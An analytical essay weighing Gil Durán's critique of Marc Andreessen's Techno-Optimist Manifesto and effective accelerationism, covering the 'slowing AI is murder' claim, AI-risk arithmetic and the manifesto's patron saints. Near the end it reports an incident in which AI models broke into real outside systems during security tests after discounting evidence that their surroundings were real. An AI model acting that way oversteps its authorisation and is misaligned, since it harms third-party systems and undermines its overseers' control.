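# Gil Durán's critique of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto and effective accelerationism

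## The manifesto, the movement and their critic

The Techno-Optimist Manifesto is an essay of about 5,200 words that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published on October 16, 2023. Andreessen co-created one of the first popular web browsers and later co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a firm that invests in AI and cryptocurrency companies. In the essay, he defends technology and free markets as the source of nearly everything good in human life and calls for speeding both up. Many readers took it as a manifesto for effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that wants technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. Gil Durán, a California journalist who once worked for Democratic politicians, is one of the sharpest critics of Andreessen's circle of investors.

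Andreessen and Durán disagree about whether techno-optimism is political. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, calls it "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and says that its adherents include people on both the left and the right. Durán treats accelerationism as part of a political program. KQED's page for a radio discussion with him, *‘Nerd Reich’ Author Gil Duran on the Tech Authoritarian Movement*, lists calls for accelerationism among the anti-democratic views that his newsletter documents, and describes their aim as "a new world order". The wording is KQED's, but it fits Durán's larger argument that a small group of tech billionaires has decided that democracy is an obstacle and wants to govern in its place.

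### What the manifesto argues

Before the manifesto, in June 2023, a16z published a narrower essay by Andreessen, the 7,000-word "Why AI Will Save the World", which addresses five fears about AI. He rejects four of them: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, take all the jobs, or cause crippling inequality. He accepts the fifth, that bad people will use AI to do bad things, and recommends countering it with existing criminal law and AI-assisted defense. He also adds a danger of his own, that China will win the race for AI. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023) reports that he told a podcast he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington.

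In October Andreessen widened the argument from AI to technology in general. He begins with the claim that everything good is "downstream of growth", and that a society that stops growing turns to fighting over what it already has, then declines. He counts only three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that only technology can last as a source, because developed countries are losing population and resources run into physical and political limits. He defines technological progress as what economists call productivity growth, which means more output from fewer inputs.

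Andreessen relies on markets to decide which technologies get built. He follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that knowledge of what people want and can make is scattered among millions of them, and that prices can gather this knowledge but a central planner can't. He also cites William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value. Because the other 98% goes to everyone else, Andreessen calls innovation in a market philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1.

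Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", a phrase from the philosopher Nick Land. In his account, a new technique makes something cheaper to produce, its price falls, and buyers spend the money they save on other things. Entrepreneurs respond to the new demand by creating new products, which requires more workers and machines, and the advances they make along the way speed up the next ones. Andreessen thinks this loop has run for hundreds of years and need never end. He defines accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" that keeps the loop going.

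The loop runs on intelligence and energy, and Andreessen wants to drive both "to infinity". AI supplies the intelligence, while nuclear fission, and later fusion, supplies the energy. He wants everyone to consume as much energy as people in rich countries do, and then a thousand times as much. He pictures physical goods as cheap as pencils and a population of 50 billion or more.

If all this is right, anyone who slows technology down prevents the good it would have done. This is why Andreessen calls slowing AI a form of murder and includes the precautionary principle and "tech ethics" in his long list of enemies. But the conclusion doesn't follow as easily as he suggests. One can agree that technology as a whole has made people much richer and still think that a particular technology needs a safety rule or a delay. Andreessen himself granted in the June essay that "many new technologies have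 led to bad outcomes".

Andreessen denies that his manifesto is political. He argues that abundance comes before politics, because people who have plenty are free to choose how to live, and under what religion or politics. The denial is fair as far as parties go, since he endorses none, but he takes sides on many questions that legislatures decide. He opposes a universal basic income, wants the United States to build the nuclear plants it never built, and wants America and its allies to have military strength. The columnist David Meyer (2023) objected the day after the manifesto appeared, in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and he is plainly right that it is political.

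Andreessen names authoritarianism as an enemy, alongside statism and socialism, and writes that technologically strong liberal democracies "safeguard liberty and peace". The manifesto's politics are not necessarily anti-democratic, and anyone who cites it as evidence for Durán's thesis has to account for those lines.

### Effective accelerationism

E/acc is about seventeen months older than the manifesto. A Twitter user who called himself Beff Jezos, after the founder of Amazon, announced it in May 2022 in a post he later admitted was partly a joke. Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, winter 2024) traces the philosophy to late-night conversations in Twitter's audio rooms early in the pandemic between Jezos and a handful of others, many of them frustrated engineers at large technology companies. Another founder went by Bayeslord. In December 2023 Forbes revealed, against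 his wishes, that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, whom Fortune (2023) describes as a former Google quantum computing engineer.

Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, had put the doctrine in writing two months after the announcement. They begin with the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself into forms that absorb and dissipate that energy better. From this and a related theorem in statistical physics, they conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and converts it to entropy. In their account, living things do this, and do more of it by reproducing, so evolution is a special case. Intelligence is the same process on a shorter timescale, since a thinking creature can spot new resources within its own lifetime.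 Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made of many such creatures, and capitalism moves resources toward the ones that are useful to civilization. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence too, and e/acc's purpose is to help it along.

They base their case against regulation on a theorem from biology by the statistician Ronald Fisher. As they state it, the rate at which a population's average fitness changes is proportional to the variance in fitness among its members, so selection can't change a population whose members are all alike. They argue that regulators understand society through simple models and suppress its variety to make it easier to control, and that the resulting uniform society adapts badly to anything new.

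Much of this is analogy. The theorem about dissipation compares how likely a process is with how likely the same process is to run backwards, so it can't be used to rank civilizations. Thermodynamics also describes the direction of a process rather than its speed, which is awkward for a movement about speed. The bigger gap is moral. Even if the universe does lean toward societies that burn more energy, it doesn't follow that anyone should help. A commenter on the notes, which describe following the "will of the universe", imagined a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body should nourish younger living things.

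The name "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) is a jab at effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of effort into the risk of AI causing human extinction. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. More than a thousand people signed at the start, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. E/acc supporters call people who want such limits "decels", but not all of them dismiss safety work. Asparouhova reports that Bayeslord called "reliability engineering" valuable and said he wanted the "apocalyptoids" to lose.

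Andreessen took up the cause publicly. He added "e/acc" to his Twitter profile, named Jezos and Bayeslord among the manifesto's "patron saints", and listed deceleration among its enemies. He left out the movement's thermodynamics and argued like an economist, though he had come round to the physics by August 2025, when he discussed it on a podcast (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025, *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*). He also differs from Jezos and Bayeslord on doctrine. They profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that they would be content for machines to carry intelligence onward, and Jezos counts himself a post-humanist. Andreessen insists that the techno-capital machine serves people and "may be the most pro-human thing there is".

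Asparouhova makes the best sympathetic case for the movement. She argues that the public turned on the technology industry after the 2016 election, and a generation of engineers learned to be ashamed of their work. The loss of nerve went further with AI, whose builders sounded the alarm before it had done any clear harm. In earlier technological revolutions, according to the scholar Carlota Perez, inventors promoted their inventions and the reckoning came later, usually after a financial crash. E/acc told AI's builders that building difficult things was honorable, a correction Asparouhova considers long overdue. She admits that the movement has no real agenda and calls it a "cultural mirror".

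She also distinguishes e/acc from neoreaction, the anti-democratic school associated with Land and the blogger Curtis Yarvin, which she describes as another response to the same backlash. She argues that e/acc has no party, citing a Twitter poll in which its supporters split about evenly between left and right. She acknowledges that the poll was informal, and she was writing before much of the industry backed Donald Trump in 2024.

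The founders' own words give Durán's critique some support. In a footnote to their notes, Beff Jezos and bayeslord are excited about the network state, the investor Balaji Srinivasan's proposal for new, privately founded countries, and they imagine an archipelago of these competing for members and capital. Fortune reported that Verdon, defending the power of billionaires on a podcast in December 2023, called it "kind of proof-of-stake voting", a reference to a cryptocurrency arrangement in which those who hold more coins have more say. Both remarks are about who should rule, though neither is a plan to end democracy.

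Other critics think the philosophy hardly matters. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White calls both EA and e/acc "a thin philosophical veneer" on impulses the industry has always had. If she is right, Durán risks taking the doctrine more seriously than its adherents do, because he takes what they write very seriously.

### Gil Durán and his method

Durán told Benson his life story in *It's all AI and bots and space travel*. He wrote for the San Jose Mercury News from 1998 to 2001, until the dot-com crash dried up the advertising, and was mopping floors in West Oakland when he met the politician Jerry Brown. He later worked for Brown, Dianne Feinstein and Kamala Harris. Durán says he spent 17 years in politics, while Fresh Air's *'The Nerd Reich' tracks the 'unmasking of Silicon Valley's true politics'* (2026) gives the figure as 15. In 2018 he returned to newspapers and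 ran the opinion pages of the Sacramento Bee, then the San Francisco Examiner, before working independently.

Durán came to his present subject through local politics. During San Francisco's recall elections of 2021 and 2022, he saw tech investors spending heavily on the city's political fights and could not understand why they were so right wing. He found a possible answer when he read about the network state. He wrote to a number of editors, one replied, and in 2024 he published a five-part series in The New Republic. After his reporting on Srinivasan went viral, someone in the cryptocurrency world wrote to tell him that people there had been calling these men "the Nerd Reich" for years. Durán gave his newsletter that name, and in August 2026 he published *The Nerd Reich: Silicon Valley Fascism and the War on Democracy*.

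Durán's book draws mostly on what its subjects have said in public. "None of my book came from secret documents," he told Fresh Air, though he also spoke to people who wanted to remain anonymous. In Democracy Now!'s *The Nerd Reich* (2026), he says much of the book is in its subjects' own words, from podcasts, interviews and long essays. He asked all of them for interviews, but most did not answer. Yarvin declined but sent him many long emails.

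The great advantage of this method is that readers can check it. When Srinivasan's defenders accused Durán of making his story up, he could point to the links and the videos. The method also works well for tracing influence when people name their sources. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, has said that a 1997 book predicting the end of the nation state was one of his reasons for starting the company. JD Vance cited Yarvin by name in 2021, before he became a senator and then vice president.

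Durán's claims of influence are harder to support when the evidence is a resemblance. Yarvin had long urged a purge of federal employees under the acronym RAGE ("Retire All Government Employees"), and in 2025 Elon Musk's DOGE carried out mass firings. Durán treats Yarvin's proposal as the source of the firings, and on Democracy Now! he even counts it as an echo that both names are four-letter acronyms. He has better evidence, including a Washington Post report that people in the administration had read Yarvin. But he also writes that it isn't clear Trump has ever heard of Yarvin, a point the host of Fresh Air raised with him.

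Public statements also have to be read for tone. Yarvin wrote that a future city might turn unproductive people into biodiesel, then said he was joking, and Durán reports both statements. Yarvin is a central figure in Durán's book, but it would be a mistake to quote him as a guide to what Andreessen believes, because his own *A techno-pessimist manifesto* treats techno-optimism as a medical condition. Durán gives more direct evidence of Andreessen's sympathies in The New Republic's *The Tech Baron Seeking to Purge San Francisco of “Blues”*, where he quotes Andreessen's blurb for Srinivasan's book on the network state. The blurb praises Srinivasan's "output per minute of good new ideas", which is good evidence that Andreessen admires him but leaves open whether Andreessen wants the new countries.

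The manifesto's praise for liberal democracy complicates Durán's critique. He does not mention the manifesto in his interview with Benson or on the Democracy Now! broadcast, but he answers such statements in general by saying that the tech billionaires were "never libertarians" and that their earlier alignment with Democrats was mostly self-interest. That may be true, but if hostile remarks about democracy count as candor and friendly ones as cover, no quotation could count as evidence against him, and his claim has to be judged by conduct. Durán offers some evidence of that kind. He told Fresh Air that Andreessen invested in Vance's venture fund and helped finance Yarvin's software company, although an investor can back Yarvin's software without sharing his support for monarchy.

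## The claim that slowing AI is a form of murder

In the manifesto's passage on intelligence, Andreessen accuses people who slow AI down of killing. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he writes. "Deaths that were preventable by the AI that was prevented from existing is a ..." He doesn't say who the murderers are. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* took him to mean regulators, and Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) anyone who pauses AI development. Both readings fit, since he objects to "any" deceleration.

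Just before this he writes that AI can save lives "if we let it", that medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and that AI can fix scores of common causes of death. His examples are car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. He gives no figures. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. AI will prevent deaths that would otherwise happen.
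2. Anyone who slows AI down delays this, so some people die who would have lived.
3. Whoever causes the delay is guilty of those deaths, as a murderer is.

### Lives saved and lives delayed

There is good evidence that AI can catch diseases that doctors miss. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women that compared radiologists using AI with the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for the standard method, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

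The trial counted cancers rather than deaths. Earlier detection probably saves some lives, but the results don't show how many, and they support very few conclusions about regulation. The 2023 open letter asked for a pause only on models more powerful than GPT-4, which would not have affected mammography. Meyer made a similar point when he asked who wanted to slow medical AI down.

The trial is also an awkward example for anyone who thinks caution kills people. To find out whether the AI worked, the researchers had to give about half the women the older method. If reading with AI does save lives, some of those women may have missed that benefit. Taken literally, Andreessen's sentence implies that the trial slowed AI down, yet the trial is one of the best reasons hospitals have to adopt the technology.

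The number of deaths a delay causes depends on which AI it holds back. If a rule kept hospitals from using a proven system for a year, the people that system would have saved that year would die. A pause on training the largest general models would probably cause fewer deaths at first, because a new drug also has to go through trials and manufacturing, which the pause doesn't affect. It might cause more later, if those models turn out to be the ones that find the cures.

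Andreessen does have an example of caution leading to deaths. He blames the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that a new technology should wait until it has been shown to be safe, for holding back nuclear power. He calls this "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". Power companies burned coal instead, and coal smoke has killed far more people than reactors have. But he draws a rule for all technologies from this one case.

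### Killing and failing to save

Murder normally means killing someone on purpose. A regulator who delays a medical device usually hopes to protect patients, and doesn't know who, if anyone, will die because of the delay.

Philosophers have long argued over whether letting someone die is any better than killing them. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), James Rachels imagined two men who each want a young cousin dead for an inheritance. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other plans to do the same, but sees the boy slip and hit his head, and stands there while he drowns. Rachels thought the second man no better than the first, and it's hard to disagree. But both men want the boy dead, so the case does little to support Andreessen's claim about people who slow AI without wanting anyone to die.

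Andreessen could reply that people who slow AI stop others from attempting a rescue, which is worse than failing to attempt one themselves, just as blocking an ambulance is worse than failing to call one. This is a better argument, and his phrase "prevented from existing" suggests that he has it in mind. He also needs it, because if merely leaving a lifesaving product unbuilt were murder, every venture capitalist who has turned down a promising medical start-up would be a murderer.

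Whether it is wrong to block a rescue depends on the reason for blocking it. A harbormaster who keeps a lifeboat in port because he thinks it will sink with its crew may be mistaken, and people may drown as a result, but that doesn't make him a murderer. We would ask how good his reasons were and whether he held the boat longer than he had to.

### The deaths that AI might cause

Andreessen counts the people whom AI would save and leaves out the people whom it might kill, an omission that Meyer also noticed. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that AI would save 1 million lives a year, so that a one-year delay costs 1 million lives. Suppose also that AI might cause a disaster that kills all 8 billion people, and that researchers would use the year to make the disaster less likely. The delay breaks even when

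reduction in risk × 8 billion = 1 million.

The break-even reduction in risk is 0.0125 percentage points, or one chance in 8,000. If the year's work lowers the risk by 0.1 points instead, the delay saves 8 million lives on average and loses 1 million. Roughly 60 million people die each year of all causes, and even if AI would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would break even if it lowered the risk by 0.75 points.

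None of this shows that a delay is a good idea. It might not lower the risk if researchers don't know how to use the time, and it could raise the risk if a less careful developer took the lead. Nobody can measure a change of one in 8,000 in the chance of something that has never happened. Many people also distrust arguments in which a tiny chance of an enormous disaster outweighs deaths that are close to certain. But someone can favor a delay because they think it would save lives on balance. They may be wrong, and the way to find out is to check their numbers.

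In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen had already rejected the fear that AI will kill everyone, and in the manifesto he professes belief in "not Utopia, but also not Apocalypse". If that risk is zero, a delay can't reduce it, and the arithmetic supports his conclusion. So the murder argument depends on a separate argument that AI is safe, which he doesn't make in the manifesto. He also accepted in June that bad people will use AI to do bad things, so he can't assume that AI will cause no deaths.

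### The list of enemies

Toward the end of the manifesto, in a section headed "The Enemy", Andreessen says a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life has been going on for sixty years. He gives twelve names for it. Three are familiar from arguments about AI and the internet: tech ethics, existential risk, and trust and safety (the industry's term for protecting users from abuse). Most of the others come from business and environmental policy, such as stakeholder capitalism, sustainability, de-growth, the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and ESG (the environmental, social and governance standards that some investors apply to companies). The list also includes risk management.

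Andreessen then names the enemies, which include stagnation, central planning, socialism, authoritarianism, bureaucracy, corruption, monopolies, cartels, censorship, the "ivory tower", deceleration and depopulation. The last enemy is Friedrich Nietzsche's Last Man, who has given up striving and wants only to be comfortable. Andreessen is especially angry about the precautionary principle, which he calls "deeply immoral" and wants to jettison "with extreme prejudice".

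Hardly anyone favors stagnation or corruption, and risk management looks sinister only because the manifesto groups it with them. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) otherwise treats him as an important thinker, but says he "jumps the shark" near the end of the manifesto.

Andreessen answers readers who find the list menacing by writing, "Our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas." He promises to explain to the people "captured" by these ideas that their fears are unwarranted, and he invites everyone to join him because "the water is warm". This is condescending, since he also attributes resentment and rage to them, but it is clearly not a threat.

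The reply that Andreessen's enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, conflicts with his sentence about murder. Ideas can't commit murder, so if slowing AI is murder, at least some of his enemies are murderers and therefore bad people. He also blurs the distinction in his list of enemies, where he attacks experts for "playing God with everyone else's lives" and accuses "our elites" of wanting more suffering and death. Perhaps he meant "murder" as hyperbole. In that case the reply stands, but the accusation is then only that delay has downsides, which most advocates of AI regulation would accept.

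### Durán on politics as war

In his newsletter and interviews, Durán does not seem to have answered Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder. He comes closest when he questions whether tech billionaires care about preventable deaths. He told KQED in December 2025 that they use their power "not to solve hunger, not to solve preventable deaths", but to build a sphere of influence free from democracy. Andreessen's argument could be sound, however, even if he did not care about these deaths.

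Durán has also made an accusation much like Andreessen's. In *Silicon Valley's Billionaire Cults Are Coming for Democracy*, he told the podcaster Kelly Hayes that, by some predictions, DOGE's cuts to American foreign aid will lead to millions of deaths in poor countries, and that his book calls this a "Silicon Valley genocide". His accusation is stronger than Andreessen's in one respect, because people already depended on that aid, whereas most of Andreessen's lifesaving AI had yet to be invented. But genocide, like murder, requires intent, and cutting a budget without caring who dies is a different wrong from setting out to destroy a people.

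Durán also criticizes the tech right more generally for treating politics as a war for survival. He draws on the novelist Umberto Eco, who grew up under Mussolini and argued in the essay *Ur-Fascism* (1995) that fascists see life as permanent warfare and so expect a final battle, after which they will control the world. He also draws on Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party. Schmitt held in *The Concept of the Political* (1932) that politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy, and that an enemy is a group one may have to fight to the death. Durán told Guerrero (2026), in *“The Nerd Reich” is the book Silicon Valley elites don’t want...*, that Trump's movement wants to restore a lost hierarchy by "demonizing and purging its opponents", and that the tech right shares this idea.

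Durán makes this case mainly about Peter Thiel, who gave four lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September and October 2025. Durán told KQED that Thiel builds his theory on Schmitt and identifies the Antichrist with anybody who opposes accelerating capitalism and technology. He told Hayes that Thiel's Antichrist will seize total power by preaching "peace and safety", and that Thiel puts Greta Thunberg, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and AI regulation in that role. In *Silicon Valley's Fake Christianity Enables Tech Genocide*, Durán suggests that Thiel does this because he is terrified that the public will scapegoat tech billionaires and wants to place the blame elsewhere. Durán thinks that such arguments "inherently lead to violence".

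Durán is not always careful with details. He told Hayes that none of Thiel's picture of the Antichrist comes from the Bible, but one part of it, the phrase "peace and safety," comes from 1 Thessalonians, where Paul warns that sudden destruction will come upon the people who say it.

Applying any of this to the manifesto extends Durán's case. Barrett (2026) reviewed *The Nerd Reich* in *Thinking About the 'Tech Fascists' and What to Do About Them* and found the book mostly about Thiel. Durán told Benson that the last chapter, which brings everything together, is called "Antichrist".

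The extension is about half right. Andreessen does describe his opponents as being against life, and calling a policy murder treats its supporters as criminals. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* finds the same habit in e/acc, which presents humanity with a choice between accelerating and dying. Durán also told KQED that tech investors appeal to the very distant future to justify no regulation, and Andreessen argues similarly when he appeals to patients whom an unbuilt AI would have cured.

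But the manifesto has no final battle. Schmitt's enemy is a group of people, while Andreessen claims to be fighting ideas. He also wants to win his opponents over, whereas Thiel's Antichrist is not someone to persuade. Schmitt provides a better criticism of the murder sentence than Durán does. He warned that people who claim to fight for humanity come to see their opponents as outlaws from it, and then feel free to do anything to them. Anyone who believed that AI regulators were murdering people by the million would have little reason to negotiate with them.

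Durán is open to much the same criticism. It is strange for him to say that fascists see politics as an existential battle, because he told Hayes that we are indeed in one, "a war of the billionaires against everyone else", and that "it's us or them". In fairness, he also told KQED that not everyone should hate billionaires, and the resistance he praises consists of protests and local campaigns against data centers.

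### Durán on AI risk

Like people who fear that AI will kill everyone, Durán wants to restrain AI companies, but he doesn't share their fear. He told Hayes that a "mega super AI" "may not even be possible or realistic in any way". He regards the talk of extinction as a sales pitch in which the industry tells investors that AI will destroy us all unless they pay the right people to develop it.

Other writers made similar arguments in September and October 2026. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that such warnings advertise how powerful the technology is. According to Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), they also distract from the damage that AI is already doing. In a pair of essays on the news site Zeteo, the AI researcher Nate Soares argued that the threat is real, and the tech critic Paris Marx (2026), in *Big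 AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, replied that the greater threat is the one the companies themselves pose to the environment.

Durán is closer to Marx than to Soares, but he worries most about power. In *Gil Durán Maps the Rise of the 'Nerd Reich'* (Hendrix, 2026), he says the billionaires see AI and cryptocurrency as their weapons for ending democracy. In *Put the billionaires on a leash* (2026), he grants that AI could be powerful in many ways and says the danger lies in "the people designing it to be dangerously powerful". He told Benson that we have a right to technology, and that the problem is the shrinking group of people who control it.

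If an elected government took over the leading AI company and continued its research, much of Durán's objection would no longer apply. Soares's objection would still apply in full, because an AI that nobody can control is just as dangerous if a government owns it.

One flaw in the sales-pitch theory is that a warning can be both profitable and true. The theory also fits Andreessen badly, because he stands to gain as much from AI as almost any investor, yet he dismisses the doom and promises cures. Durán makes a better argument when he asks Hayes why, if this technology could kill everyone, we would leave it to the private sector. We wouldn't let corporations independently develop weapons that could destroy the planet. The question matters whether or not superintelligence is possible. Andreessen has to answer it too, because if AI will determine whether millions of people live or die, it's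 hard to see why investors should set its pace.

Durán's doubts about superintelligence look weaker than they did when his book came out in August 2026. The next month, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The result makes it much harder to treat superintelligence as mythology, though it is not itself superintelligence, which would have to outdo people at nearly everything.

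Tracing the danger to the people who design AI also has a problem. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and the models discounted the evidence that their surroundings were real. Durán could fairly answer that Anthropic chose to build these models and run these tests, and that the public had no say in it. But nobody at the company wanted the break-ins, and a more democratic owner could have made the same mistake.

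## The manifesto's list of influences

Andreessen ends the manifesto with a list of 56 "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism". He offers it "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations" and promises that anyone who reads these people will become a techno-optimist. Most criticism of the list has focused on Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, an Italian poet who helped to found fascism, and Nick Land, a British philosopher who despises democracy. Durán judges tech investors largely by what they read, but only a few of the names on the list support his case.

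### Who is on the list

The saints sort roughly by occupation, though some would fit in more than one group.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Economists and economic historians | 20 | Adam Smith, Friedrich Hayek, Milton Friedman |
| Writers on technology, business and progress | 12 | Stewart Brand, Kevin Kelly, Virginia Postrel |
| Scientists, mathematicians and inventors | 8 | Ada Lovelace, John von Neumann, Richard Feynman |
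| Philosophers | 5 | Bertrand Russell, Friedrich Nietzsche, Nick Land |
| Historians and political writers | 5 | Frederick Jackson Turner, James Burnham |
| Twitter accounts | 3 | Beff Jezos, Bayeslord, Pessimists Archive |
| Artists | 2 | Andy Warhol, Filippo Tommaso Marinetti |
| Fictional characters | 1 | John Galt |

More than a third of the manifesto's "patron saints" are economists, most of them defenders of free markets, and most of its argument comes from them. Andreessen takes his case against central planning from Hayek, for example, and uses David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage to argue that machines won't cause mass unemployment.

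Several names make the list hard to read as a far-right canon. Russell was a socialist who went to prison for opposing the First World War. Brad DeLong worked in Bill Clinton's Treasury. William Nordhaus won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change and favors a carbon tax, which is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's hostility to sustainability. Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar, studied why people resist new technologies and took their reasons seriously.

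A few less notorious names on the list fit Durán's thesis better. Burnham, an American former Trotskyist, argued in *The Machiavellians* (1943) that a small minority rules every society, whatever its constitution says. He took the idea partly from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who is also on the list. Someone who believes this can still prefer liberal democracy, because rival elites keep one another in check, but won't think that the people really govern. Galt, the hero of Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, leads the country's inventors and industrialists to a hidden valley while the government they left behind collapses. Rand's plot is closer to the plans that alarm Durán than anything Ricardo wrote.

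### Marinetti and the borrowed lines

Andreessen borrows from Marinetti's 1909 Futurist Manifesto in a section called "Becoming Technological Supermen", where he says only that he is paraphrasing "a manifesto of a different time and place". He writes that "beauty exists only in struggle", that every masterpiece has an aggressive character, and that technology "must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown" to make them bow before man.

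Artefacts of Writing's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto revisited* (2025) traces the passage to the seventh of Marinetti's maxims. The first two sentences match an English translation word for word. In the third, Andreessen changed one word, replacing Marinetti's "poetry" with "technology".

The change makes the sentence more literal, because a vaccine really does attack something that was killing people before anyone knew what it was, while a poem can attack the unknown only in metaphor. Read that way, Andreessen's version is an overheated description of medical research. It fits most other technology poorly, since designing a better dishwasher, for example, doesn't require violence.

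Andreessen also left out much of Marinetti's manifesto. Two maxims later, Marinetti glorifies war as "the world's only hygiene", along with militarism and scorn for women. Global Nerdy (2023) reprinted that passage two days after Andreessen's manifesto appeared. Andreessen's view of war is nearly the opposite. His main moral argument for markets is that they give peaceful work to people who might otherwise "raise armies and start religions". He also thinks building technology can absorb the human drive to gain territory.

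Still, Andreessen took more from Marinetti than the three sentences he borrowed. His manifesto reminded the journalist Clive Thompson of Marinetti's lines on the love of danger and the beauty of speed. Andreessen says he believes in "aggression" and in "leaps into the unknown", and shortly before the borrowed passage he praises the "eros" of the train, the car and the skyscraper. Both men write in short declarations that begin with "we".

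Within days of the manifesto's publication, Vice's *Major Tech Investor Calls Architect of Fascism a ‘Saint’ in Unhinged Manifesto* (October 2023) pointed out that Marinetti co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto of 1919 and founded a futurist party that merged with Mussolini's movement. Vice added that calling him a saint "is a choice", since there were other futurists to pick from.

The criticism is fair, although the history is more complicated than it suggests. The lines Andreessen borrowed predate fascism by ten years. The 1919 Fascist manifesto, which Marinetti wrote with the syndicalist Alceste De Ambris, called for an eight-hour day, votes for women and a heavy tax on capital, so its economics are far from Andreessen's. Marinetti walked out of the Fascist congress in 1920 because he thought the party was turning reactionary, but he came back and supported Mussolini until his own death in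 1944.

### Nick Land on capitalism and democracy

Andreessen's debt to Land is easier to establish. He credits Land by name for the phrase "techno-capital machine". Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a repost of a New Yorker profile, reports that Andreessen has called Land his "favorite philosopher".

Land taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and led a group there that mixed philosophy with science fiction, amphetamines and rave music. In a 1994 talk called "Meltdown", he described the Earth as "captured by a technocapital singularity" that dissolves the social order. He had a breakdown in 1998, left academia and resurfaced in Shanghai, by then well to the right politically. The academic Benjamin Noys coined the word "accelerationism" in 2008 to describe Land's view of capitalism. Left-wing writers adopted the word first, then neo-Nazis who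 wanted to cause social collapse through terrorism, and much later the founders of e/acc. Neoreaction is also called the Dark Enlightenment, after Land's 2012 essay *The Dark Enlightenment*.

Land thinks capitalism is itself a kind of artificial intelligence. Lê explains in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)* how this could work. Competition forces companies to spend most of their profits on better means of production, which bring in more profits to spend in the same way. Prices show which improvements succeeded. Eventually the means of production become an end in themselves, and what people wanted from them no longer matters. Andreessen describes almost the same loop, but in his version endless human wants drive it, and everyone who buys things benefits.

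Land's case against democracy is partly an old complaint that voters take from productive people and give to unproductive ones. In conversation with Lê, he gives a more interesting argument, which he credits to Curtis Yarvin. An owner's right to a house or a share certificate lasts only as long as a government chooses to protect it. Hayek and Ludwig von Mises, both of whom Land admires, described how markets would work under a state that respected property, but they couldn't explain how to get such a state. Yarvin's solution was "sovereign property", a corporation that is also a state and can defend what it owns. Land doesn't fully accept this solution, but he thinks no theory of capitalism can avoid the problem.

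This argument leads from the largest group on Andreessen's list to neoreaction, and Yarvin came from the libertarian circle around the Mises Institute. But it doesn't have to end there, because if property always depends on politics, that is also a good reason to want courts that can restrain a government and voters who can remove it. A corporation that answers to nobody protects its shareholders' property, but everyone else in its territory still owns things only with its permission.

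### Land against optimism

Andreessen and Land disagree most about human control. Andreessen defines accelerationism as a "conscious and deliberate" effort and insists that people will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". Land thinks acceleration leaves people no time to deliberate. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), he predicts that his readers will be "too slow to deal with it coherently". In Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* (2025), he says, "You can't command the process, but you can move with it."

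Land isn't an optimist either, as d'Ancona notes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*. He told Sobchak that optimism and pessimism are emotional categories that don't apply, and that "the acceleration isn't progress". In "Meltdown" he wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near future". When the musician Grimes asked him at a party in San Francisco whether AI would eat the universe, he predicted that AI would persuade her this was more beautiful. Reading Land seems unlikely to turn anyone into a techno-optimist, though Andreessen promises it will.

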